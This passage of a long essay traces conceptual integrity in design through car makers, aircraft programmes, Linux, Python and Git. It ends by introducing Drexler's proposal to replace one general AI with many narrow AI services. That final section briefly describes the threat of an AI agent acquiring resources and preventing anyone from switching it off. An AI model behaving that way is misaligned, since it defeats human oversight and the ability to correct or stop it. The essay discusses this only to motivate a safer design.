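Brooks cared more about the finished design than about the hours it took. Clark and Fujimoto came closest to this subject in *The Power of Product Integrity*, a 1990 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. They divided product integrity into two kinds. **Internal integrity** means that a product's structure suits its function, with parts that fit, work well together and use space well. **External integrity** means that its performance matches customers' expectations, including those they can't put into numbers.

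Internal integrity includes compatibility and the trade-offs needed to make parts work well as a whole. External integrity goes beyond Brooks's idea of conceptual integrity. The heating company's product would gain conceptual unity if "Away" meant the same thing on the panel and in the app, but it would still lack external integrity if most owners wanted the heating to detect automatically that they had left. Brooks also designed for users, but he judged a system mainly by how much it could do relative to the number of concepts a user had to learn.

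Cars also make it harder to separate architecture from implementation. The customer feels the stiffness of the body and the mounting of the engine, so a leader who controlled only the specification would miss much of what makes the car coherent. Heavyweight managers therefore have good reason to deal directly with working engineers as they translate a concept into technical choices step by step. In Fujimoto's example, the phrase *jinba ittai*, the unity of horse and rider, is translated into a tight feeling in the cabin, which then determines the size of a seat.

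The 1991 book measured the result for 22 organisations with an index that combined ratings of overall quality, manufacturing quality and design quality with changes in market share. Two Japanese companies and one European luxury maker scored the maximum of 100, but the other six Japanese companies scored between 23 and 80, so being fast and efficient evidently did not guarantee a good car.

According to Fujimoto, heavyweight organisations did best on lead time, productivity and product quality. But the four European luxury makers averaged 84 on the quality index, compared with 58 for the eight Japanese companies, even though project managers tended to have the least authority in Europe. Clark and colleagues described communication inside European engineering departments as mostly informal and sustained by an "engineering tradition". A company that has made similar cars for decades may therefore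 need a less powerful project leader. The index is also a rough measure of coherence because it includes market share, which can change with exchange rates or a rival's mistakes.

*Three Footnotes to "Heavyweight Product Manager"* (Kuwashima, 2013) suggests that Clark and Fujimoto's "lightweight" category was too broad. Kuwashima points out that they applied it both to companies that coordinated their departments well but had weak links to customers and to companies with the opposite problem. Those two groups would need different remedies.

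### When Western companies copied the role

In the following years, American and European car makers gave their project managers more power, which provided a better test than the original comparison. Early results were encouraging. Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, found that both regions had made significant progress towards Japanese performance, which they attributed to changes in the use of suppliers, overlapping phases and project management.

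Data from a longer period are less favourable to the case for strong project leaders. Nobeoka and Fujimoto combined three rounds of the survey into a sample of 74 projects that reached the market between 1980 and 1998. By about 2000, Western companies rated their project managers as roughly equal to Japanese ones in status and influence. Yet Japanese companies still needed about 1 to 1.5 million hours for a standardised car, while Western companies needed 2 to 3.5 million. American hours had fallen until the early 1990s and then risen again.

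Nobeoka and Fujimoto argue that Western managers had become heavyweight in only one respect. They had nearly full responsibility for the layout, performance targets and coordination between departments, but less responsibility than Japanese managers for the concept and the marketing plan. Their explanation may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can argue afterwards that an unsuccessful manager was not truly a heavyweight.

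Nobeoka and Fujimoto also offer team size as an explanation that does not depend on the leader. In the late 1990s, an average Japanese project had 105 full-time members who stayed for at least a year, while an American one had 424 and a European one 348. They attribute the larger Western teams to narrow job categories in the Western labour market, which a single company cannot easily change. Western companies were also focusing on more valuable cars at the time, and stricter safety and environmental rules were adding work everywhere.

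Strong project leaders had drawbacks in Japan too. In *International Comparison of Product Development Performance in the Automotive Industry*, Fujimoto (1996) writes that excessive reliance on the industry's development skills, including its powerful product managers, led to "excessive design". This is close to the over-elaboration Brooks feared from architects. A manager who makes one car coherent also has little reason to share parts with the company's next one. The management scholar Michael Cusumano told TCS that projects had become too self-contained and shared too little with one another, which made new cars expensive.

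### Toyota's chief engineer

Toyota's version of the role began with Kenya Nakamura, who led the development of the first Crown. Eiji Toyoda, later the company's president, created the post for Nakamura and protected it. Nakamura's deputy, Tatsuo Hasegawa, had learned a similar system in the aircraft industry, and he wrote down the principles of the job.

Toyota's chief engineer is responsible for a model from planning to sales. According to Ballé's *Toyota chief engineers have no power?* (2018), the chief engineer decides the car's architecture and makes the important trade-offs between attractiveness, cost, regulations, product technology and production technology, sometimes down to small details. NASA's chief engineer, by contrast, mainly checks a manager's decisions.

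The chief engineer describes the intended car in a concept paper called the *shijisho*. According to a blog post, *chief engineer* (2008), chief engineers first work out what customers value, then communicate this along with performance objectives for the whole vehicle, so that everyone on the programme has the same goals. Brooks's manual specified behaviour exactly, whereas a concept paper has to explain what the car is for, so that engineers can use it to judge questions nobody foresaw.

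Almost none of those engineers report to the chief engineer. John Shook, who worked for Toyota for 11 years, describes the arrangement in the Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Remarkable Chief Engineer*. When he encountered it, Toyota had about 15 engineering departments and about 15 vehicle programmes. A chief engineer had a small support team and needed work from about ten of the departments, whose managers employed the engineers and appraised their performance. Shook was surprised when a chief engineer said "I have no power", and again when a department manager explained that departments could refuse a request they thought was wrong.

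When a department refuses, the chief engineer has to win the argument with better knowledge or find another solution, though some of the most famous chief engineers were dictatorial. Ballé reports constant tension between chief engineers, who want the newest features, and departments, which prefer proven designs and must make sure existing production lines can build the car. The people who know the details of a specific technical decision usually work out a compromise. Chief engineers also have informal power, because whether they ask for a designer again affects that designer's career.

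Under this arrangement, one person is answerable for the whole car and makes its trade-offs, while the departments keep authority over the specialists and can object. It also depends on support from above. Nakamura often said that he could not have succeeded without Toyoda's backing, and he was once demoted after telling a board member, in front of the rest of the board, that the man had no dreams for the company.

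Shook and Ballé both admire the system, and some of Ballé's account is second-hand. Ballé also notes that Toyota considers its record of developing great chief engineers very mixed, though books rarely mention the less successful ones. *Another look at how Toyota integrates product development* (Sobek, Liker and Ward, 1998) lists leadership by product heads as only one of six mechanisms, alongside mutual adjustment, close supervision and three forms of standardisation. In 2016 the company reorganised around products instead of functions, explaining that coordination across functions was taking a disproportionate amount of time and effort (Toyota, 2016).

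### The Boeing 787

Japanese car makers had shown that a company can delegate detailed design and still make a coherent product. They typically set a part's basic design, outer form and performance, and the supplier worked out the rest. In the 1990s they had suppliers work more closely with them, and one company had more than 1,600 suppliers' engineers on its premises. Nobeoka and Fujimoto suggest that shorter schedules made this necessary, because a supplier cannot design a part alone early in a project, while the layout and interfaces are still changing.

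Boeing moved in the opposite direction when it launched the 787 airliner in 2004. It had usually given suppliers finished drawings to build from, but now about 50 main partners would design and build large parts of the aircraft, manage their own suppliers, and deliver sections with wiring and other systems already installed. Mitsubishi made the wings, for example, and Alenia and Vought made large parts of the fuselage. Boeing planned to join the sections in about three days.

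L. J. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer formerly at Douglas Aircraft, had warned against this kind of plan in an internal paper, *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001). He argued that outsourcing requires more engineering from the main contractor, which must define parts precisely enough to fit at first assembly and help suppliers that get into difficulty. Without that work, he argued, higher assembly costs cancel the savings on parts. He also warned that the main contractor can perform no better than its least capable supplier, and that the suppliers would earn most of the profit.

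He was largely right. The first fuselage sections reached Boeing without many of the systems that partners were supposed to have installed, and often without proper records of the missing work. When mechanics brought the nose and the neighbouring fuselage section together in 2007, they found a gap of about 8 mm. Boeing had planned the first delivery for May 2008 but made it in September 2011, more than three years late.

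Boeing then took back much of the integration. It bought Vought's 787 factory in South Carolina and, in two steps, the neighbouring plant where Vought and Alenia had joined fuselage sections. It also sent its own engineers to suppliers and opened a centre near Seattle to track production problems worldwide.

Christopher Tang, Joshua Zimmerman and James Nelson, in *Managing New Product Development and Supply Chain Risks* (2009), emphasise that Boeing relied on a shared web-based system to track its suppliers' progress, but that some suppliers did not enter accurate and timely information. Suresh Kotha and Kannan Srikanth similarly argue in *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (2013) that Boeing's main difficulty was not seeing enough of what its partners were doing. Boeing had a programme head and a chief engineer throughout, so a leader's authority was not enough without knowledge of the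 suppliers' work.

The 787 is still a single case, and its delays have several possible causes. It was the first large airliner with a mostly composite fuselage, there was a worldwide shortage of fasteners, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for eight weeks in 2008. A company that did all the work itself might also have been late, though it probably would have known which parts were missing.

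### The Airbus A380

Airbus had a different problem with the A380, which contains about 500 km of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring for sections of the fuselage with an older version of the design program CATIA, while their colleagues in Toulouse used a newer one. The two versions did not exchange all their data correctly, so a change at one site did not reliably appear in the other's model. When the sections reached Toulouse for final assembly, many wire bundles were too short or did not follow the route that the surrounding structure required.

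Workers had to pull out wiring and refit it by hand. By October 2006 the programme was about two years behind schedule, and Airbus's parent company expected the delays to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion by 2010. Airbus moved the sites to common design tools for later aircraft.

Airbus's sites lacked a *shared representation*, a single up-to-date model of the aircraft that every site could consult and trust. More skilled negotiation would have helped little while each site saw a different version of the aircraft on its screens. A leader could have helped earlier by requiring everyone to use the same software, but this was difficult because Airbus had only recently become a single company and its national sites still guarded their own methods.

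The representation does not have to be technically advanced. In the late 1990s, American car makers made nearly all their final drawings in three dimensions, while Japanese companies made only 49% of theirs that way. Nobeoka and Fujimoto nevertheless found that the Japanese were better at catching clashes between parts before building a prototype. A manager at one company recalled covering the walls of a room with flat drawings and bringing in the engineers responsible for each part to check them together and argue about the design.

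### Engine makers that know more than they make

*Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), by Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt, examines how much knowledge of its suppliers' work an integrator needs to keep. It studies aircraft engines, concentrating on the control system, which regulates the fuel flow and other settings. In the 1980s, digital electronics replaced hydraulic and mechanical controls. Engine makers bought much of the new equipment from specialists, but interviews and patents showed that they also maintained their own expertise in it.

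Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons why such knowledge is worth paying for. Technologies inside one product improve at different speeds, and engineers cannot always predict how changing one component will affect the others. For example, a faster electronic control might make it safe to run the compressor closer to the point where its airflow breaks down. The best blade shape may then change, even though the control still plugs into the engine the same way. The control supplier doesn't design blades, and the blade designers may not know what the new electronics can do, so somebody at the engine maker has to understand both well enough to see the opportunity or the danger.

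The argument also implies that how much integration a company needs depends on its component technologies. If they advance at a similar pace and affect one another predictably, published interfaces are enough, and the company can buy parts without knowing much about them. If they advance unevenly and affect one another unpredictably, the company does better to keep design and production in-house. If only one of these difficulties is present, it can buy components from outside but needs engineers who understand them.

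The study covered only a few large engine makers, all of which had survived, and patents are an imperfect record of what a company knows. It therefore cannot show how an engine maker would have fared without the extra knowledge. But it does give a reason why that knowledge might be necessary, whereas the statistics on car projects could not explain why strong leaders might be. It also shows that the knowledge was held by whole groups of specialists, who together understood far more than any chief engineer could.

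## Open-source software and Brooks's later position, 1991–2021

Linux is the strongest apparent counterexample to Brooks's claim because, like OS/360, it is operating-system software. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, released the first version in 1991. It was a *kernel*, the core program of an operating system, which shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among all the other programs. The code was *open source*, so anybody could read, copy and change it. Thousands of programmers, most of whom never met, extended it, and Linux now runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone.

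### The cathedral and the bazaar

The way Linux was developed greatly surprised Raymond (1997), as he writes in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He had worked on open-source programs for ten years but believed that only an expert or a small group working in isolation could build something as complex as an operating system, much as master builders made cathedrals. Torvalds instead released unfinished versions often and delegated whatever he could. The Linux community looked to Raymond like "a great babbling bazaar of differing agendas and approaches".

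He later explained in *Beyond Brooks's Law* that, based on Brooks's count of the communication paths between programmers, he had expected a system with thousands of contributors to be unstable.

Raymond's answer is mainly about debugging. If many people use a program, they run into different faults, and somebody is likely to find the cause of each one obvious. He summed this up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Testers also need to talk only to the program's maintainer, so a thousand of them need 1,000 links, compared with 499,500 if they all had to coordinate with one another. Raymond tried the method on fetchmail, a program that collects email, and judged it a success, though he chose, ran and assessed that project himself.

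Raymond also concedes a good deal to Brooks. He thought a project's leader must recognise other people's good design ideas, though the leader need not be a brilliant designer. He also thought it would be very hard to start a project in the bazaar style, because contributors need something that already runs. Fetchmail grew out of an existing program, and Raymond notes that Torvalds began by reusing code and ideas from Minix, a small Unix-like system for teaching operating systems. The bazaar model therefore explains less about where a design comes from than about how a crowd can repair and extend it.

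### Who decides what goes into Linux

Linux has a much clearer chain of command than the word "bazaar" suggests. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, some 2,000 developers take part each year, and a release with about 13,000 changes comes out every two or three months. Only Torvalds merges changes into the *mainline*, the official version.

Suppose a programmer improves the software for a wireless network card and posts the change to a mailing list, where other developers criticise it. If the wireless networking maintainer accepts the change, they add it to their own copy of the kernel. The maintainer for all networking then takes the change from that copy and, during a two-week "merge window", asks Torvalds to take all the collected networking changes. Each person in this chain mostly trusts the one below, and there are rarely more than two or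 three links.

Torvalds could not review every change himself. Nearly 1,000 changes a day enter the mainline during a merge window, so spending five minutes on each would take him more than 80 hours a day. For the 2.6.38 release, he personally selected 112 of more than 9,500 changes, just over 1%.

The project also checks how the parts fit together before they reach him. Another maintainer regularly combines the subsystems' pending changes in a trial version called linux-next. If one team changes how programs call a central function while another writes new code that calls it the old way, the conflict shows up there. After the merge window, developers spend six to ten weeks fixing faults, and they take it especially seriously when a change breaks something that used to work.

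The Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* describes a division close to the one Brooks drew between architecture and implementation. Developers try to keep the interface to users' programs stable but deliberately leave the kernel's internal interfaces free to change. Linux has no equivalent of the System/360 manual, so its existing behaviour largely defines the interface. Developers may therefore have to preserve old mistakes because a program relies on them, as IBM did with the curios of the 1401.

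Maintainers can settle most questions within their own areas, but disputes across a boundary may need Torvalds. In February 2025 some developers wanted drivers written in Rust, a newer programming language, to use a memory interface that Christoph Hellwig helped to maintain. Hellwig objected to having a second language in the kernel, and neither side could impose an answer on the other. Torvalds replied that maintainers could keep Rust out of their own code but had no say over how other people's code used theirs.

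Linux development can continue without Torvalds for a while. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, completed a release in 2018 while Torvalds took a break. In January 2026 the project added a succession procedure to its documentation. If Torvalds could no longer do the job and had not arranged a handover, the organiser of the latest maintainers' summit would have 72 hours to open a discussion with the summit's invitees about how to run the mainline. They would not have to choose another single leader.

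Torvalds's role is therefore closer to Low's on Apollo than to that of an architect who writes the specification. He relies on specialists to propose and examine changes, which he can refuse. That power probably affects many changes he never looks at, because maintainers know roughly what he will accept.

### Python replaces its leader with a council

The programming language Python is a useful comparison because its leadership passed from one person to several. Guido van Rossum released it in 1991 and had the final say over its design for 27 years, under the joking title "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Anyone could write a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP), which van Rossum or a delegate then accepted or rejected.

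In July 2018 van Rossum accepted PEP 572, which added a second symbol, `:=`, for naming a value in the middle of a calculation. Many developers thought this made programs harder to read. He resigned as leader soon afterwards without appointing a successor, writing that he never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and find that so many people despised his decisions.

The core developers, who have the right to change Python's official code, considered several replacements, including another single leader. In December 2018 they voted for an elected steering council of five. Under its charter, PEP 13, the council can accept or reject any proposal but should seek consensus and use its formal powers as little as possible. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and the core developers can remove the council by a two-thirds vote. They hold an election after each main release,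 now every year. Python still has this system in 2026.

The council has made difficult decisions. In 2017 van Rossum accepted a change to how Python handles notes about data types. The council postponed it in 2021, after developers of widely used libraries warned that it would break their software, and later chose a different design. The council also approved a plan to remove a central lock that keeps Python from running several threads of a program in parallel, a change that affects almost every part of the system.

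One of the council's early decisions, in 2021, was to accept *pattern matching*, which lets a program choose what to do according to the form of its data. This raised a question of conceptual unity because names work differently in patterns than in the rest of Python. Elsewhere, reading `limit` gives its current value. In a pattern, the plain name `limit` matches anything and takes on the matched value, while a dotted name such as `settings.limit` is compared with the data. The council rejected an alternative proposal that would have marked the difference more explicitly. Van Rossum helped design the feature, so the committee was not solely responsible for the inconsistency.

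Python also had duplicate features while Guido van Rossum was in charge. One of the project's best-known maxims is that there should be one, and preferably only one, obvious way to do something. Yet by 2016 the language had four standard ways to insert values into text, because each new one improved on the last and removing the old ones would have broken programs.

It is hard to say whether the council has made Python more or less coherent, because there is no Python that kept van Rossum as leader to compare it with, and he sat on the first council himself. The council also inherited nearly three decades of design, so it resembles the later builders at Reims more than the 150 people who specified OS/360. It has shown that an elected group can keep developing a mature language, but it has not had to design a new one.

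In 2023 Python's five-member steering council, which has authority over the whole language, delegated some of its work on the type system to a new typing council, a small group of architects for that part of the language. Several programs check Python code for errors in data types, and they sometimes disagreed because the rules were scattered across old PEPs. The typing council took charge of a single specification and a set of tests that show how far each program follows it.

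### How far a change can spread

Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin compared Linux with the Mozilla web browser before their study of matched pairs of programs, which supported Conway's law. Netscape had developed the browser as a commercial product and released its source code in 1998. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2005), which reported the comparison, also used propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect.

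MacCormack and colleagues explain the calculation in their later paper with six files. File A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F can affect E directly, then C, and then A. Each file also counts as depending on itself, so A depends on six files, B on two, C on three, D on one, E on two and F on one. That makes 15 dependencies out of a possible 6 × 6 = 36, so the propagation cost is 42%.

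For a large program, a computer writes the direct dependencies as a matrix *M*, with a 1 wherever one file uses another. The square of *M* shows chains of two steps, the cube chains of three, and so on. The computer adds these matrices to the identity matrix, which makes each file depend on itself, and replaces every positive number with 1. If the resulting entries are *v*ᵢⱼ and there are *N* files, the propagation cost is

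(1/*N*²) Σ *v*ᵢⱼ.

If C no longer uses E, the example loses only one of its five direct dependencies, but the total falls from 15 to 11 and the propagation cost from 42% to 31%. A single dependency can therefore affect the propagation cost more than several others combined.

| Program | Propagation cost |
|---|---|
| Mozilla, first public version, 1998 | about 17% |
| Linux, version of similar size | about 6% |
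| Mozilla after its redesign, late 1998 | about 3% |

Each of the first two programs had about 1,700 files, so a change could reach about 290 files on average in Mozilla and about 100 in Linux. Linux, written by a distributed community, was then the more modular program. Mozilla's developers later redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and within months it had a lower propagation cost than Linux. Most of them still worked for Netscape, so they had written more modular code without first becoming a distributed community.

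*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, the version of the study published in *Management Science* in 2006, describes its results as exploratory. It concludes that different ways of organising work are associated with different software structures, but that managers can also change a structure on purpose. Because the study compared only two programs, it could not separate the effect of the organisation from the differences between a browser and an operating system.

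The measure also counts only function calls, so it misses the effects files have on one another through shared variables, which one file sets and another reads. *Maintainability of Linux Kernel* (2001) examined 391 versions of Linux, and Stephen Schach and colleagues reported in a 2002 journal article that connections through shared variables were increasing much faster than the code. The 2001 report also quotes Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, as saying that the quality of Linux "varies drastically", but notes that he gave no measurements.

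Propagation cost is an even weaker measure of conceptual integrity. It is calculated from the design structure matrix, and neither captures clashes such as the one between the two "Away" buttons. The comparison with Mozilla is evidence about how easily programmers can work on separate parts of Linux, but Brooks was mainly concerned with what the user has to understand.

### What Brooks still believed

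Brooks changed his mind about information hiding but not about the need for a system architect. In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he wrote that he was more convinced than ever of the importance of conceptual integrity and that appointing a system architect was the most important single step towards it. In his university course, he made even teams of four students choose a manager and a separate architect.

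Brooks did accept that one person cannot design every part of a very large product. In that case, he thought the master architect should divide it where the boundaries are simplest and give each part an architect who reports to the master. Those architects can divide their own parts in the same way. This hierarchy is much like that of Linux, except that the kernel's maintainers mostly choose among designs that other people send them.

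In a 2007 talk in Montreal, Brooks looked outside computing to argue that most great works came from one mind and the rest from two, not from teams. His examples included Homer, *Beowulf*, Michelangelo, Brunel's bridges, the Wright brothers, and Gilbert and Sullivan, who wrote the words and the music respectively. He still thought modern designers had to work in teams, because engineering now needs specialists, companies are in a hurry, and some tasks are too large for one person.

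The blog post *Fred Brookes on Online Collaboration* (2008) reproduces the notes that Dan Weinreb, one of the designers of the language Common Lisp, took on the talk. According to Weinreb, Brooks approved of delegating design but not of sharing it. The heating company's architect could delegate decisions about the app's screens to one person. But if two people were jointly responsible for the meaning of "Away", they would have to negotiate every detail.

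Brooks expanded the argument in *The Design of Design* (2010). Anderson (2014), in *The Design of Design, Part Two*, a university lecture on the book, sets out the cost of learning. If one person needs a time *l* to learn about a problem and a time *d* to design a solution, the work is *l* + *d*. If *n* people share the job, all of them have to learn about the problem, so the work is at least

*nl* + *d*.

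For example, if learning takes two months and designing takes ten, one designer finishes in a year. Five designers need at least 20 person-months instead of 12, because each of them has to learn first. They could still finish in four months if the design divided perfectly and they never had to talk to each other. Brooks thought design work rarely divides so well. Somebody has to decide how to split it, the first attempt usually leaves gaps, and the designers have to redo work when they discover some of their misunderstandings late.

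But Brooks thought collaboration was valuable for finding out what users need, brainstorming, holding competitions between alternative designs, and reviewing a design. Like Raymond's debugging, these tasks benefit from having more people. Ten reviewers can find more faults than one, and their comments do not have to agree, because somebody else decides what to do about them. Brooks and Raymond agreed more than their metaphors suggest, since both wanted many people to look for problems and a few to choose among conflicting solutions.

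Anderson, who taught software engineering at the University of Colorado, thought Brooks was unfair to researchers who study computer-supported cooperative work. He accused Brooks of attacking a caricature of the field and then making recommendations that most of its researchers would accept.

### Did Linux inherit its concepts from Unix?

Brooks had long admired Unix. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, which he reprinted in 1995, he contrasted products that have enthusiastic fans, such as Unix, Pascal and Smalltalk, with useful ones that do not, such as Cobol, PL/I and MS-DOS. He attributed the first group to one or a few designers. Unix fits this explanation, since Thompson and Dennis Ritchie created most of its basic ideas, but MS-DOS fits less well because it also began largely as the work of one programmer, Tim Paterson.

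In *The Design of Design*, Brooks also took Raymond's bazaar seriously as a way of designing, particularly when the builders are also the users. This lets a defender of his theory answer the example of Linux by suggesting that thousands of people may have been able to extend it coherently because two people had already worked out the concepts.

Torvalds set out to write Linux as a system like Unix, and in 1991 he asked other Minix users where he could find POSIX, the written standard for such systems. A Unix user new to Linux already knew what a file, a process and a pipe were. Because the many contributors had all learned these ideas elsewhere, they did not have to reach agreement on them.

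Linux and Sun's Solaris both took their basic concepts from Unix, but Unix did not determine how their developers divided the code. MacCormack and colleagues point out that the two systems served similar purposes, yet the propagation cost of Solaris was about three times that of Linux. By the time of their study, people other than Torvalds had written about 95% of the Linux code.

A better test of the reply is a part of Linux for which Unix had no model. *Control groups*, which joined the kernel in 2008, let an administrator limit how much memory, processor time or disk traffic a set of programs may use. In the first version, each kind of resource could have its own arrangement of groups, so a program could belong to one group for memory and a different one for disk traffic. Linux often holds data in memory before writing it to disk, and if the two arrangements differed, the kernel could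 not reliably determine which group the disk traffic should count against.

The developer Tejun Heo led a redesign that put all resources into a single tree of groups. The redesign became official in 2016. Heo wrote in its documentation that the first version "grew without oversight and developed a large number of idiosyncrasies and inconsistencies". For example, some of the original controllers ignored the nesting of groups.

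This is only one feature, and Linux has developed others without such trouble, but its development went much as Brooks would have predicted. Contributors with no common set of concepts made parts that worked separately but did not form a coherent whole, and a maintainer responsible for all of them had to reorganise the design. The case also shows that an open project can recover from an incoherent start, although both versions stayed in use for years because some programs relied on the old one.

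### Who designed Brunelleschi's dome?

The computer scientist and poet Richard Gabriel attended Brooks's 2007 talk and disagreed with the history it presented. In *Designed as Designer*, Gabriel (2008) argues that the lone designer usually has hidden collaborators, and that one of them is the thing being designed.

Gabriel chose Brunelleschi's dome on Florence cathedral because Brooks had used it as an example of one mind at work. But Arnolfo di Cambio had designed the cathedral long before Brunelleschi was born, and Neri di Fioravanti had made the model of the dome. Neri's model showed a pointed, eight-sided dome without outside buttresses, and every later master builder had to swear to follow it. Brunelleschi worked out how to build the dome without a huge wooden frame to hold up the bricks until the mortar set. His methods included laying bricks in a herringbone pattern, and he invented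 hoists to lift the materials. Gabriel considers the lantern at the top to be Brunelleschi's main or only architectural contribution.

The wardens of the cathedral initially approved Brunelleschi's method for only part of the dome's height. They expected to learn from the finished courses how to continue, which is what Gabriel means by an object taking part in its own design. He gives a similar example from programming. In 1975 Gerald Sussman and Guy Steele wrote a small language to explore a theory of *actors*, program parts that send one another messages. Once it worked, they looked at what they had built and found that the code for running actors was identical to the code for running ordinary functions, a unity they had not planned.

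Gabriel also gives an example of human collaborators. T. S. Eliot brought Ezra Pound a draft of *The Waste Land* of about 1,000 lines, which Eliot called "sprawling" and "chaotic". Pound's cuts and comments helped to reduce it to 434 lines. Much of the poem's unity came from Pound, who is not named as its author.

These cases refute the idea that coherent designs come complete from a single mind, but they weaken Brooks's practical advice less. In his terms, Neri was the dome's architect and Brunelleschi its very inventive implementer, so Brooks had a good example of separating the two jobs but credited the wrong man. Eliot accepted many of Pound's suggestions, but he could have refused them, and Brooks also wanted architects to take good ideas from others. Gabriel would answer that Neri had collaborators and models of his own. He surely did, but having many influences is different from having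 many people with the right to decide.

His criticism of the list of great works is harder to answer. The list contains only successes, so we cannot tell from it how often each method succeeds. If individuals make 1,000 designs and teams make 100, and 1% of each are great, the list will contain ten works by individuals and one by a team, even though both methods succeed equally often. Individual work was the usual practice in most of the arts Brooks mentioned, so we should expect individuals to dominate the list.

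Brooks had made a similar mistake about business in the same talk. He said that the first company to sell a new kind of product tends to get 40 to 45% of the market. Gabriel cites a study of 66 product categories by Gerard Tellis and Peter Golder, who found that the first company's share averaged 6%. Earlier researchers had often left out pioneers that failed and treated a surviving company, such as Gillette, as the first.

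A list of famous works also depends on who got the credit. Gabriel describes an experiment from the 1960s in which people listened to two men solve word puzzles equally well. The experimenter told them that only one of the men, chosen at random, would be paid. Most listeners still thought the paid man had done better. If people judge designers this way, they may remember Brunelleschi as the author of the dome partly because he received the honours.

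### Jackson's concepts and the redesign of Git

Brooks did not say exactly what to look for in an incoherent product, which made his theory harder to test. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to do so in *The Essence of Software* (2021). He describes a program as a collection of *concepts*, each a small piece of behaviour that users can understand separately. A concept has a name, a purpose, stored information, and actions that change that information. It also has an *operational principle*, a short story that shows how the actions achieve the purpose.

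The trash can on a computer is one of his examples. Its purpose is to let people undo a deletion, and its operational principle is that you can recover a deleted file until you empty the trash. This description is more useful than a list of buttons because a designer can check whether the software behaves as described and whether that behavior serves the purpose.

Jackson proposes three main criteria for choosing concepts. *Specificity* means concepts and purposes should match one to one. *Familiarity* means designers should normally reuse a concept that users already know, and make it behave as users expect. *Integrity* means a concept should still follow its own operational principle when a designer combines it with others. If a file-sharing service emptied one person's trash whenever somebody else cleared a shared folder, the trash concept would lose its integrity, even if each feature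 worked correctly on its own.

Before the book, Jackson and Santiago Perez De Rosso had applied a version of this theory to Git, the program most software teams use to record changes to their code and combine their work. Torvalds wrote the first version of Git in 2005 to manage Linux. Git suits the kernel's huge number of changes, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, it has a reputation for being difficult to learn and use.

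Perez De Rosso and Jackson listed Git's concepts, matched them with purposes, and looked for mismatches. For example, a programmer halfway through a new feature may need to fix an urgent bug. Git offers *branches*, or separate lines of work, so the programmer should be able to leave the feature in one branch and fix the bug in another. But all the branches normally share one set of working files. Depending on which files the programmer has changed, Git either carries the unfinished changes into the other branch or refuses to switch. The programmer then has to save the incomplete work as if it were finished, or learn another concept, the *stash*, to put it aside.

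Git also has a *staging area*, where users collect changes before recording them. A file can therefore have one version on disk, a second in the staging area and a third in the last recorded copy. The staging area lets experts choose exactly what to record, but beginners often don't know which version a command will use.

*Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git* (2016) described an alternative called Gitless. It had no staging area, and each branch kept its own unfinished changes, so users no longer needed the stash. The two researchers compared the faults they had found with questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and they watched a small group of people use both Git and Gitless. The results suggested that the theory had identified real difficulties, but the study was too small to measure the benefit reliably, and the researchers had chosen which faults to fix. Gitless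 never became popular, probably in part because a programmer's colleagues already use Git.

Git's developers made one change in line with Jackson's theory. The `checkout` command can either switch branches or discard changes to a file. In 2019 they added a separate command for each purpose, `switch` and `restore`. They kept `checkout` because many people and programs rely on it, so Git now has two ways to do each job.

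Git complicates Brooks's theory because Git's problems came from both its original designer and later contributors. The staging area, one of the main problems in the study, dates from the first version, which Torvalds designed alone. He was thinking about speed and the needs of kernel developers, not students. Other contributors later added many of the confusing commands.

### What a reader can check

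Jackson's method lets someone who did not design a product look for many of the failures that Brooks described. They first list the product's concepts and write a purpose and an operational principle for each. On the heating company's wall panel, the operational principle for "Away" would be "if you press the button, the house stays at 12 degrees until you press it again." In the app, it would be "if you choose a return date, the heating stays off until then." Comparing the two immediately shows that "Away" names two different concepts.

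The reader can then look for two concepts that do the same job, one that does several jobs, and purposes that no concept serves. A harder check is to combine concepts and see whether their stories remain true. For example, if the controller also has a frost guard meant to keep the house from ever falling below 5 degrees, the reader can set the app to "Away" in January and see which of the two takes precedence.

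People can still disagree about the results. One designer might say that "Away" has a single purpose, looking after an empty house, while another might separate saving gas from protecting the pipes. The number of faults depends on who is right, and Jackson's criteria do not define what counts as one purpose. Nor can they be used to determine whether a faithful copy of a familiar concept is better for customers than an unfamiliar one that saves more gas.

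Trade-offs between parts are harder still. A list of concepts would probably not include how often the sensor sends its readings, and measuring propagation cost would not reveal the problem either. A reader could measure how far the rooms overheat and how long the battery lasts, but somebody would still have to decide how many years of battery life a more comfortable house is worth.

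## The proposal to replace one general AI with many AI services, 2019–2025

In the 2010s, most writers on the dangers of advanced AI imagined a single, very capable agent pursuing a goal in the outside world. Such an agent could become dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch the agent off. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, thought this picture had too much influence. In 2019 he proposed AI services as a safer way to get the same benefits.

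If Brooks was right that a coherent design has to come from one mind, the services will produce work that does not fit together unless a single mind directs them. Putting one in charge may bring back the danger Drexler wanted to avoid.

### A translator that only translates

Drexler's standard example is language translation. A translation service would do better work if it knew more about chemistry, law and history, and it might eventually know more than any human. Its job would still end when it had translated the text. Training it for both quality and low cost also pushes it to use all its computation for translation, much as designing a car for racing makes it useless for carrying passengers.

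Drexler also separated doing a job from learning to do it. A translation system does not need to be able to redesign itself, because other systems can develop better translators. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler had taken a similar approach to nanotechnology, where he came to favour precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

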